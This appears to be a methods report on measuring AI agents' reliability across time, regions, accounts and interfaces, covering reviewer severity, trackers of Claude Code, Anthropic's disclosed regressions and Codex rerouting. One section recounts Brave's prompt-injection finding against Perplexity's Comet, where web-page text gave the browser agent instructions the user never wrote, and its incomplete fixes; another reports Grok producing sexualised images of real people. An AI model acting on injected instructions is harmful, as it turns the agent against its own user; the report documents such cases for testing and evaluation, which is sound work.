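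One reviewer, A, scored part of every batch. A second, B, joined on May 21 and scored about half of each batch from then on. In the batches they shared, B's scores averaged 0.79 SD lower than A's. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as the sum of three things:

score = agent's true reliability + reviewer's severity + chance

A batch average therefore depends on who scored it. Reviewer A scored the whole batch of May 9, and reviewer B scored 43% of the batch of August 10. Even if the agent had stayed the same, B's stricter scoring would have lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 SD. The raw average rose by 0.13 SD over those three months, but the rise was 0.48 SD after adjusting for the reviewers' severity.

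Over the whole five-month period to August 10, the adjusted index rose by 0.53 SD, while the trend in the raw scores was almost exactly flat. Anyone who read only the raw averages would have missed the improvement. As part of that improvement, the share of interviews with a fault in the structure of the conversation fell from 63% to 23%.

The adjustment works because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, so a difference between them cannot come from a change in the agent. It assumes that neither reviewer got easier interviews and that their severity stayed constant, though the gap between their scores varied from 0.53 to 0.90 SD. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose slightly faster than the adjusted index. However, if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the result would look the same as an improvement in the agent.

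Subtracting one fixed amount from B's scores would not have been enough, because the gap between B and A varied with the type of problem. B was 1.40 SD stricter than A about pauses but hardly differed on whether the video froze, probably because reviewers have to judge how long a pause is too long. In the same batches, B flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or speech badly out of step with the picture, less often than A did.

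Critical failures also did not track the index. Their estimated rate rose from 2.8% of interviews in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Around the April 12 release, the index rose by 0.20 SD while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recording system rather than in the interviews. Still, an outside tester who published only an overall score could have reported an improvement while critical failures were becoming more common.

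Support tickets give some independent evidence that the agent improved. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. But the candidates also changed, with the share of interviews for software jobs rising from 17% in March to 27% in May. Because the recordings contain no information about the job, Zhang and Esposito cannot rule out that easier interviews explain part of the improvement. They also do not claim that testing the agent caused it to improve, since the firm tested the whole service and had nothing to compare it with.

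### When the grader changes

Many agent tests use a language model as the judge, and Zhang and Esposito advise treating each new version of that model as a new reviewer. The xbench team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade every answer, including its own. If Google later withdrew or altered that model, the next round's scores would come from a judge whose strictness is unknown. As with human reviewers, the tester can keep the old answers and have the new judge grade a sample of them, which shows how much the two judges' scores differ.

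Replacing an automatic test with human judgment can change scores substantially. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. In a smaller review of 31 fixes for 27 problems, METR found only one problem where the automatic tests had rejected a valid fix. A tester who used the automatic tests in March and human reviewers in June would probably record a drop in performance even if the product had not changed.

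METR made these reviews easier to interpret by having the maintainers also review a random half of the original human-written fixes, which shows how strict they were with work that the projects had accepted. If a project had several maintainers taking part, METR divided the fixes among them at random so that no one got all the harder cases.

The tester's scaffold can also change. Epoch AI, which uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for its public scores, significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores from before and after the upgrade are comparable only for models that it ran on both scaffolds.

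A grading method that never changes can miss new kinds of fault. The firm behind Zara also tested unreleased versions of the agent. Over several weeks from mid-May 2026, reviewers' average overall impression of these versions fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but the checklist scores barely changed because the checklist didn't cover whatever had gone wrong. A tester can guard against this by also asking reviewers for an overall impression and by saving enough of each run to regrade it later.

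### How evidence ages

The firm behind Zara released new code to customers three times in the five months, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The largest single jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 SD, came between May 21 and June 1, when there was no release. A tester therefore could not have relied on a score to hold until the next release.

Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations for the jump. Someone at the firm may have changed a setting or prompt stored outside the code records, the supplier of the underlying models may have changed one without renaming it, or the interviews may have been different. The researchers can't separate these explanations with their data, so they describe the jump as movement that the change log does not account for, and do not attribute all of it to the agent.

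They used the size of such movements to estimate how long a test result stays useful. Let P₀ be the variance of the error in the latest estimate of the agent's reliability. Suppose that reliability then changes by a random amount each week, as likely up as down, and let q be the variance of one week's change. The variances of independent changes add up, so after s weeks without a new test, the variance of the error is

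P₀ + qs

Let D be a difference large enough to matter. The typical error is the square root of this variance, and it reaches D when

P₀ + qs = D²

s = (D² − P₀) / q

Zhang and Esposito used the 0.20 SD change around the April release as D. They estimated that unexplained weekly movement has an SD of 0.086, which makes q about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply a P₀ of about 0.003. That gives s = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks.

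After five weeks, the estimate has roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong by more than the effect of a large release. Reducing that chance to 5% requires keeping the typical error below D / 1.96, and by the same formula it stays that small for only about one week.

The figure of five weeks is very uncertain. With only 14 batches, the 95% interval for the weekly movement allows anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The index also moved in a few jumps rather than a little every week. Leaving out the late May jump and the changes at the three releases brings the best estimate of q to zero, and the formula then sets no time limit. When a product changes in jumps, an old score stays accurate until the next jump and is wrong from then on. A tester could retest when a cheaper monitoring method, such as canary prompts, shows a jump.

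The formula is still useful for planning. Suppose a tester of a coding agent cares about differences of 3 points, and the product's true score typically moves by 1 point a week. One run of a 500-task benchmark with an SD of 1.5 points has a P₀ of 2.25, so the result lasts (9 − 2.25) / 1, or about 7 weeks. Nine runs reduce P₀ to 0.25 and extend this to about 9 weeks. If the product moved by 2 points a week, even the nine-run result would last only about 2 weeks. Once a score is reasonably precise, testing again later is usually a better use of money than more runs on the first date.

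An outside tester rarely knows q for a product and would need a long series of tests to estimate it. Zhang and Esposito expect q to be lower for an agent with dated model snapshots and all settings under version control, and higher for one that uses a model alias.

### Retesting a vendor's fix

A series of security tests in 2025 shows how quickly a statement about a live product can go out of date. Brave, which makes a web browser, found a weakness in Perplexity's Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent. Text on a web page could give the agent instructions that the user had not written. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, list the dates:

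| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 | Brave reports the weakness to Perplexity |
| July 27 | Perplexity makes a first fix |
| July 28 | Brave retests and finds the fix incomplete |
| August 13 | Brave tests again, and the weakness appears to be fixed |
| August 20 | Brave publishes its account |
| Later, undated | Brave tests further and finds that Perplexity has not fully fixed this kind of weakness |

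Perplexity's head of communications, by contrast, said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity may have meant the specific weakness Brave had reported, while Brave's update was about that type of weakness in general. Both statements could be true if the original demonstration no longer worked but a variation on it did.

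Brave's later finding could mean that the August fix never covered every variation, or that Perplexity later changed something that undid part of it. Repeating the exact test of August 13 would help show which happened. If the product still passed, the fix was probably too narrow, and if it now failed, an update had probably undone the fix. The timeline does not record Comet's version numbers or how many attempts Brave made on each date, so an outsider cannot determine the cause from the published account.

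The dates are still valuable. A retest found a gap in Perplexity's first fix after one day, and a tester who stopped on August 13 would have reported that the fix worked, a finding Brave later withdrew. Brave competes with Perplexity and had a reason to look for faults, but it also published the August result that favoured Perplexity.

### Public trackers of coding agents

Some outsiders test coding agents every day and publish the results. The tracker by MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It uses the program as customers do, without a scaffold of its own. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change that the tracker requires before it calls a result significant: 13.8 points for one day, 4.8 for a week and 2.3 for four weeks. From these thresholds, one can work out how often the tracker would notice a true fall of 5 points, if the product's normal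 score is known exactly:

| Period | Attempts | Threshold in points | Chance of noticing a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 | 11% |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 | 53% |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 | 99% |

The daily figure is therefore of little use except for detecting a very large drop. On the forum Hacker News in January 2026, the tracker's maker called the daily intervals "quite large" and recommended the weekly totals. The daily threshold may be stricter than necessary, because it is about what one would calculate for a new sample of 50 tasks each day. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, and they vary as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, a threshold of about 9 points would be enough. With either threshold, a tracker that tests for a change every day at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year.

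Weekly totals dilute short faults. In the same discussion, copied at Hacker News, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that a fault entered the program's scaffold on January 26 and that Anthropic removed it on January 28. If a fault lowers the score by 10 points for two days, the weekly average falls by only 2.9 points, which is below the threshold. A two-day fault would have to lower the score by about 17 points to show up in the weekly average.

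One of the creators of SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks 5 or 10 times each a day. That would detect changes of 1 or 2 points within a day, if only the model's randomness made the scores vary. The tracker's maker estimated that 50 attempts a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, 1,500 to 3,000 attempts would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription.

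The same critic argued that overloaded servers might cause some of the daily variation. Other users replied that a tracker ought to capture this, since it affects the work they get. A tracker meant to detect whether Anthropic has replaced the model should average results over busy and quiet hours, but one meant to show when the service works best should report those hours separately. Both require running the tests more than once a day.

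FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying that it always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the best available model. This suits a tracker of what customers get today. But if the score falls, the cause could be the new release, the model or Anthropic's servers. Running an older release alongside the latest one, on the same days and with the same model, would help separate the effect of the release from that of the model or servers.

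A second public tracker is harder to assess. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's daily score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7, then dropped to about 52%. Brown calls the drop significant, but the post does not give the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, a drop to 52% for one day would fall just short of MarginLab's threshold, while a week at that level would be strong evidence of a decline. Brown also picked out the drop after seeing 95 days of results, and about five of 95 daily tests would be significant by chance alone. Brown sells a service for switching between models, so he or she benefits if readers believe that models decline.

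The tasks in both trackers will eventually become too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The more tasks a product passes every time, the fewer are left that could show an improvement. A tracker that moves to harder tasks should run the old and new sets side by side for several weeks, because otherwise nobody can tell a change in the product from the effect of the new tasks.

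## Differences between regions, accounts and interfaces on the same day

A tracker that tests one account every day measures what the vendor serves to that account. A tester with another account, or in another country, can get a different score on the same day even if the vendor has changed nothing since the day before. These are the main causes:

| Cause | Can the tester see it? | How to control for it |
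|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Sometimes, from a release note or a new menu item | Use several accounts, or wait until the vendor says the rollout is complete |
| Randomised product experiment | Rarely | Spread the runs over many unrelated accounts |
| Subscription tier | Usually, though not always which model it includes | Test every tier that the claim covers |
| Age or identity check | Usually, because the product asks | Compare accounts that have and have not passed the check |
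| Language | Yes | Fix the language of the prompt, browser and account, then vary one at a time |
| Local law | Only if the vendor names the countries and the rule | Send the same requests from a country with the rule and one without |
| Regional data centre | Rarely, though a website can log where a browser agent connects from | Choose the region where the vendor allows it, and log the agent's address |
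| Feature withheld from a country | Yes, if it has a menu item | List the features on each account and compare only shared ones |

Nearly all measurements of these differences come from chatbots and AI search tools that answer one question at a time. The differences could be larger or smaller for an agent that carries out a long task.

### Rollouts, experiments and account types

In a staged rollout, a vendor gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest over days or weeks. In a randomised product experiment, it assigns users to different versions at random and compares the results. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, treats both as established tools for evaluating AI products. It also mentions holdbacks, in which a company withholds a change from some users to measure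 its long-term effect. An account in a holdback could stay on the old version after the vendor has announced the new one. Some other experiments, such as shadow evaluations, would not affect an outside score, because the company runs two models on the same live request but shows the user only the current model's answer.

If the vendor keeps each account in one group, extra runs on a single account cannot reveal an experiment, but extra accounts can. When a new version reaches a random share f of accounts,

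chance that n accounts all miss it = (1 − f)^n

If 10% of accounts get a new version, a tester with five accounts will miss it 59% of the time. A tester needs 29 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume the accounts are unrelated, but a vendor may assign everyone at one company to the same group. Few outside testers can pay for 29 subscriptions, so they will usually miss small experiments. Announced products can also vary between users. For example, changes to Claude Code reached different portions of its traffic.

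Differences between subscription tiers are easier to see. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges of Auditing* that in April 2026, everyone with a ChatGPT account got GPT-5.3 Instant by default, but only paying subscribers could use GPT-5.4. They also tested Health in ChatGPT, a mode for personal health questions that OpenAI began to offer more widely in the US on July 23. They selected the mode by hand for 50 patients' questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. Even testers with the right plan in the right country should therefore record whether the feature was active in each run.

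Testers can use separate accounts to see how a user's age affects a product's behavior. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* used accounts representing ages 13 to 17 on the chatbot's app, its website and the social network X. The same method works for testing the effect of identity checks, if testers can find people willing to take them.

### An audit of shopping advice

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues compared what shoppers see on a chatbot's website with what the company's API returns (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). They took 117 product questions that real users had typed to chatbots and sent each one three times to each of five interfaces: the ChatGPT website, the OpenAI API, the Gemini website, the Gemini API, and the AI Overviews that appear above some Google results. Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced a usable response. Almost all the rest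 were Google searches for which the researchers could not recover an AI Overview.

The design removes several of the causes in the table. Each website request came from a fresh, logged-out browser set to Amsterdam time and went through a home internet address in the Netherlands. The researchers sent the same question to the matching API as soon as they had captured the website's answer. The median delay was 0.17 seconds, which left little time for the web or the product to change.

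The answers still cited very different sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured overlap as the number of web domains cited in both answers, divided by the number cited in either. For ChatGPT, website and API answers overlapped by 12.0% on average, and 61% of pairs had no domain in common. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 43%.

Repeating a question on the same interface shows how much of this difference is chance. The sources from two requests to the ChatGPT website overlapped by 26.0%, and those from two requests to its API by 37.9%. For Gemini, the figures were 29.8% and 43.0%. If the website and the API selected sources in the same way, one request to each should produce about as much overlap as two requests to either. These mixed pairs overlapped only about half as much or less, even though they were sent almost together and the repeats were typically about two hours apart.

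The types of sources cited also differed. ChatGPT's website tended to cite technology publishers, while its API cited manufacturers more often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube. The audit compared recommended products only between the websites and AI Overviews, so it does not show whether an API user would have received different buying advice. When a question was repeated on ChatGPT's website, the overlap in products was only 18%. This understates the overlap because the audit counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as two products.

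Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat each website and API as separate systems and do not attribute the gap between them to the access method alone, because they could not confirm that both used the same model and setup. ChatGPT's website does not show logged-out users which model they are using. When asked, the chatbot answered GPT-5.6 Luna, the model the researchers used through the API, but they could not verify this. Gemini's website did list the model they used through the API, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Google could still have used different settings or search components.

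### Scores through an interface and through an API

Accuracy can also differ, though different sources do not necessarily mean worse answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, a Stanford team (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sent questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Once every browser and API session was ready for a question, they submitted it to all of them within seconds. They repeated this five times, rotating between several accounts on the same plan.

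The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 points higher through the API than on the website, with gaps ranging from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Single benchmarks showed much larger gaps, including 19 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking on a test of everyday reasoning. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points on the website. Someone choosing between the two from API scores could have picked the one that did slightly worse on the website.

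Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the websites' behavior through the API. Adding copies of the system prompts that circulate online reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger because they ignore the direction of each gap. Across eight sets of tests of sampling and reasoning settings, changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort did so in only one set. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and hidden experiments or a different model behind the website could also explain the gap.

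The difference between API and chat interface results depends on the model and the task, so a tester cannot correct an API score by subtracting 3.4 points. In the health study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.3 invited the user to continue the conversation in 98% of runs on the website and 71% through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 67% on the website and 99% through the API. The direction of the difference also changed between models in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), where GPT-4o showed more harmful behaviour through the API than in the chat interface and GPT-5 showed slightly less.

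### Location and language

To measure the effect of location, a tester has to keep the question fixed and know how much answers vary between identical requests. Chen and Koudas (2026) did both in *Location, Location, Generation*, sending 300 questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini APIs and asking each one twice in every setting. They varied the location declared in the request and, separately, the country of the internet connection. Their index is the average overlap in sources between two identical requests minus the overlap between requests from two locations, so zero means that location adds nothing to the usual variation.

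| What changed | "Near me" questions | Other questions that depend on place | Questions that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared US city | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared country | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, country of connection | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, country of connection | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

A tester using a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, would have found a large regional effect in Gemini's API but none in ChatGPT's. Changing only the declared location would have shown a large effect in ChatGPT's API but none in Gemini's, which ignored the declared location. Even for questions such as which robot vacuum is best, Gemini used different sources in different countries.

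ChatGPT's website also handles location differently from its API. In August 2026, Żatuchin asked the logged-out website for accounting software for freelancers, six times in each setting (*The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, 2026). When asked in Turkish, it listed Turkish suppliers if the connection came from Istanbul but mostly German ones if it came from Berlin. The website probably infers location from the connection, whereas an API request carries only the location the developer declares.

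Language had a separate effect. A question asked from Oslo in Norwegian produced the Norwegian supplier Fiken in all six runs and no global brand. The same question in English produced Fiken in one of six runs and global brands in all of them. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. For project-management software, however, the website named only global brands in every language tested. A regional effect found on one kind of task may therefore be absent from another.

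The widest comparison across countries is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. The rate ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of results, one for each broadcaster and language.

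With about 120 answers in each set, chance alone would put most rates between 36% and 54%, so the sets probably did differ, but country is only one possible reason. Each broadcaster's own journalists judged its answers, and some may have been stricter than others. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own news as a source, so the prompts were not identical. The EBU says it did not design the study to compare countries. In one of its examples, a Canadian broadcaster got an answer from ChatGPT that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while a Belgian broadcaster got an answer from Perplexity that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. Because the answers came from different assistants, the difference may have nothing to do with location.

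Location does not always matter. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) checked 528 health queries from five US cities in 2024 and found no significant difference in how often AI Overviews appeared. VPNs can themselves create differences. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) compared VPN companies within the same countries and found that the choice of company changed the server addresses returned for about 12% of the websites visited. A tester should use the same VPN company throughout or, better, ordinary connections in each country.

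A browser agent may connect from a different location than its user. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), one of the few measurements of agents, ChatGPT Agent always reached the researchers' test websites from servers in the European Union, while agents running on the user's computer used the user's IP address. If a hosted agent always connects from Europe, a tester in Japan would be measuring how shops treat European visitors. Testers can check for this by sending the agent to a page that logs its IP address.

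### A rule that applied only in some countries

In January 2026 X announced restrictions on Grok, its built-in chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. According to the German broadcaster DW, X said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", but X did not list the jurisdictions. The announced block covered Grok on X but not Grok's separate website and app.

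The next morning, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images, although the company had said that only paying subscribers could. Kurtenbach's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that a free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by mid-January. Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit images than Grok on X, so results depended on the interface as well as the country.

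Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. If Grok's compliance rate had not changed, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time, and the company did not say whether it had changed anything. The published totals combine the two countries, so they can't be used to compare the US with the UK.

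These checks showed that Grok still produced such images after the announcement, but not whether the country block worked, because neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported sending the same requests from both a country with a ban and one without. That comparison would need the same interface and type of account in both places, and X would have to say where the block applied. Grok was acting as an image generator here, so the case also does not show how well such blocks work in agents.

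### A paired test of two regions

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a browser agent does worse for customers in the Netherlands than in the US. The tester writes 50 tasks in English and opens six accounts in each country on the same plan. In each of six rounds, a new pair of accounts, one Dutch and one American, attempts every task once, with the two attempts at a task back to back. The Dutch account goes first in odd-numbered rounds and the American one in even-numbered rounds, so any advantage of going first cancels out. These are made-up results:

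| Round | First to run | Netherlands | US | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Netherlands | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | US | 54% | 68% | 14 |
| 3 | Netherlands | 52% | 70% | 18 |
| 4 | US | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 5 | Netherlands | 62% | 64% | 2 |
| 6 | US | 54% | 70% | 16 |
| Average | | 58% | 68% | 10 |

The six differences have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so their average has a standard error of 7.5 / √6, or 3.1. With six differences, the threshold for significance is 2.57 standard errors, or 7.9 points. The observed average gap of 10 points exceeds this, and the 95% confidence interval for the true gap is about 2 to 18 points. An average gap of 5 points with the same spread would have been too small to attribute to region. Reliably detecting a true gap of 5 points would take about 15 rounds if these tasks vary as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues and accounts within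 a country do not differ.

Using a new account each time matters because, with one account per country, a product experiment that happened to include only the Dutch account would look like a regional difference, however many runs the tester made. The tester can also compare pairs of Dutch accounts in the same way. If two Dutch accounts often differ by 10 points, a gap of that size between the countries is weak evidence of a regional difference.

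Even a clear gap could come from the websites rather than from the vendor serving Dutch customers a worse agent, because Dutch shops may show more consent pop-ups or sell different products. If a reference agent also scores about 10 points lower in the Netherlands, the websites are the more likely cause. The transcripts may show other causes, such as a safety flag that rerouted some requests.

Testing in only one country gives no data on how much scores differ between countries, however many runs the tester does. If a product's true scores in different countries have a standard deviation of 5 points, even a very precise score from one country could be 10 points away from the average across countries. Testing in ten countries chosen at random would reduce that margin to about 3 points, if the tester already knew the standard deviation.

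Translating the prompts is not enough to test how a product behaves in other regions. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a multilingual audit of the sources that chatbots cite on mental health, everyone who ran the questions was in the US. Its results for other languages therefore reflect what chatbots cite when asked from the US, and its researchers acknowledge that the testers' location may have affected which sources appeared.

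A tester in one country can still refute a claim that covers every country. If a vendor says its agent never pays without permission in any country, one verified payment made without permission in the Netherlands disproves that.

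## Vendors' own accounts of unannounced changes

Outside tests rarely show why a product's scores changed, but the vendor can check its code, server logs and settings. Anthropic and OpenAI have published details of changes that users first noticed in their results or found deep in a technical document. Four such cases, from August 2025 to June 2026, involved different layers of the product.

### Three changes to Claude Code

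In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work), but not the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. A message in the program explained the new default, but some users missed it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on Hacker News that the message gave users a chance to opt out. One user replied that they had learned of the change only after the output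 became much worse, and had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes a session after more than an hour of inactivity. By then the server has discarded its stored copy of the processed conversation, so the next request is slow and expensive. Anthropic intended Claude Code to shorten that request by deleting the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The conversation history still showed Claude's actions but not the reasoning behind them, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

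On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. The company does not name the test or give an error margin. With many tests, a drop on one could be due to chance, though that is less likely when both models drop on the same test.

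Suppose a tester ran Opus 4.6 at the default effort on tasks that each started in a new session. Anthropic's findings suggest these results:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Other fault | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in February to March 3 | High | None | Normal |
| March 4 to 25 | Medium | None | Slightly low, with faster runs |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Caching bug | Slightly low, with faster runs |
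| April 7 to 9 | High | Caching bug | Normal |
| April 10 to 15 | High | None | Normal |
| April 16 to 19 | High | Length limit | About 3% low on at least one test |
| From April 20 | High | None | Normal |

A tester who ran the benchmark on the 15th of every month would have recorded one small dip, in March. They would have missed the caching bug, because automated tests rarely leave an agent idle for an hour in the middle of a task. A developer who returned to an open session after an hour's break could have encountered the bug the same day.

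The length limit lasted only four days. If the 3% drop means 3 percentage points, detecting it on a 500-task benchmark with an SD of 1.5 points takes four runs of each version, so a tester would have needed to make 2,000 attempts within those four days. A tracker like MarginLab's, with 50 attempts a day, would have had about a 13% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16. A tracker that always uses the newest model would have compared Opus 4.7 with the limit to Opus 4.6 without it, so any improvement in the model would have hidden some or all of the drop.

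Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API with their own scaffold would have recorded no change in any of these weeks.

Anthropic's own tests and everyday use also failed to reproduce the problems at first. Some staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Even tests of public builds did not reveal the caching bug, because an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. It has promised to test every change to the system prompt more widely and to roll out risky changes gradually, though this also means that testers' accounts can differ for longer.

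### An outside analysis of Claude Code sessions

Stella Laurenzo had already posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) compares with Anthropic's report. A version with the same counts comes from benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote that version from the user's own logs for January 30 to April 1. The logs contain no fixed tasks with pass-or-fail results, so the analysis counts what the agent did, such as how often it read files before editing them:

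| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Anthropic's report supports the general complaint that Claude Code got worse in March, and the caching bug explains the forgetfulness many people described. But most of the fall in reads per edit came before March 4, when Anthropic made the first of its three changes. The logs end only a week after the caching bug began, and before Anthropic introduced the length limit.

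Cherny's reply offers a possible cause for the earlier decline. When Opus 4.6 came out in February, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. The analysis estimates that the model's typical reasoning length had fallen by about 67% by late February, and Cherny agreed that the change would have affected reasoning length. Anthropic's April report does not count the change as a fault.

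The analysis puts much of the blame on a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users and spread to all of the logged sessions between March 5 and 12. Cherny answered that the setting changes only the display. The analysis's estimates support him on this point, putting the length of the reasoning at about 560 characters just before the rollout and about 600 just after.

The user's work also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at once, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. Different projects may need different amounts of reading. Even in the period that benvanik calls good, reads per edit fell from 21.8 in one week to 6.3 in the next, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the work. A tester can avoid this problem by counting reads and edits in repeated runs of the same tasks. This requires nothing extra if the tester already saves transcripts, and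 a sudden drop could be a warning before the score changes.

### Faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs. One degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, 2025, with a growing impact from August 29. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The page lists Claude's website, the API and Claude Code among the affected services, so using the API would not have protected a tester from these faults.

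The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the fuller report that Anthropic published on September 17. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. InfoQ (2025) reports that the problems looked like normal variation at first. As in 2026, user reports helped the company isolate the bugs.

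A test of Sonnet 4 in the last days of August would probably have produced a lower score, even though the model name had not changed. Requesting a fixed snapshot would not have prevented this, because the faults were in the servers. The size of the drop would have depended on how many servers were faulty and how the service assigned requests to them.

Suppose 1% of requests get a bad answer, and an agent makes 50 requests per task. If each request can go to any server, about 40% of tasks (1 − 0.99^50) get at least one bad answer. If the service keeps all the requests in a session on the same server, only 1% of tasks are affected, though every step in them may be bad. The agent's score could therefore fall by many points in the first case, but by at most one point in the second. A test with one request per question would lose at most one point in either case.

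Anthropic's incident page described two bugs on September 9. Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12, and its September 17 report covered three bugs. A tester who used the September 9 statement to decide which old results to discard would have kept Opus 3 results that Anthropic called into question three days later.

### Codex requests answered by an older model

OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, that it would send some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. Users could know about this policy without knowing when it applied to them. On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. They turned on logging and found that `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` had answered a request, although they had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. Their post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*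 (2026), adds that this happened again after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

Codex did not yet tell users when it rerouted them. A message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes such notices as still planned. The user who quoted it also complained that false alarms about cybersecurity were locking people out of the new model.

OpenAI had warned of these false alarms. It tuned its monitor to miss as few dangerous requests as possible, which meant flagging more harmless ones. On a deliberately difficult set of examples with many borderline cases, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the model's answers that the monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. The error rate in everyday coding could be quite different.

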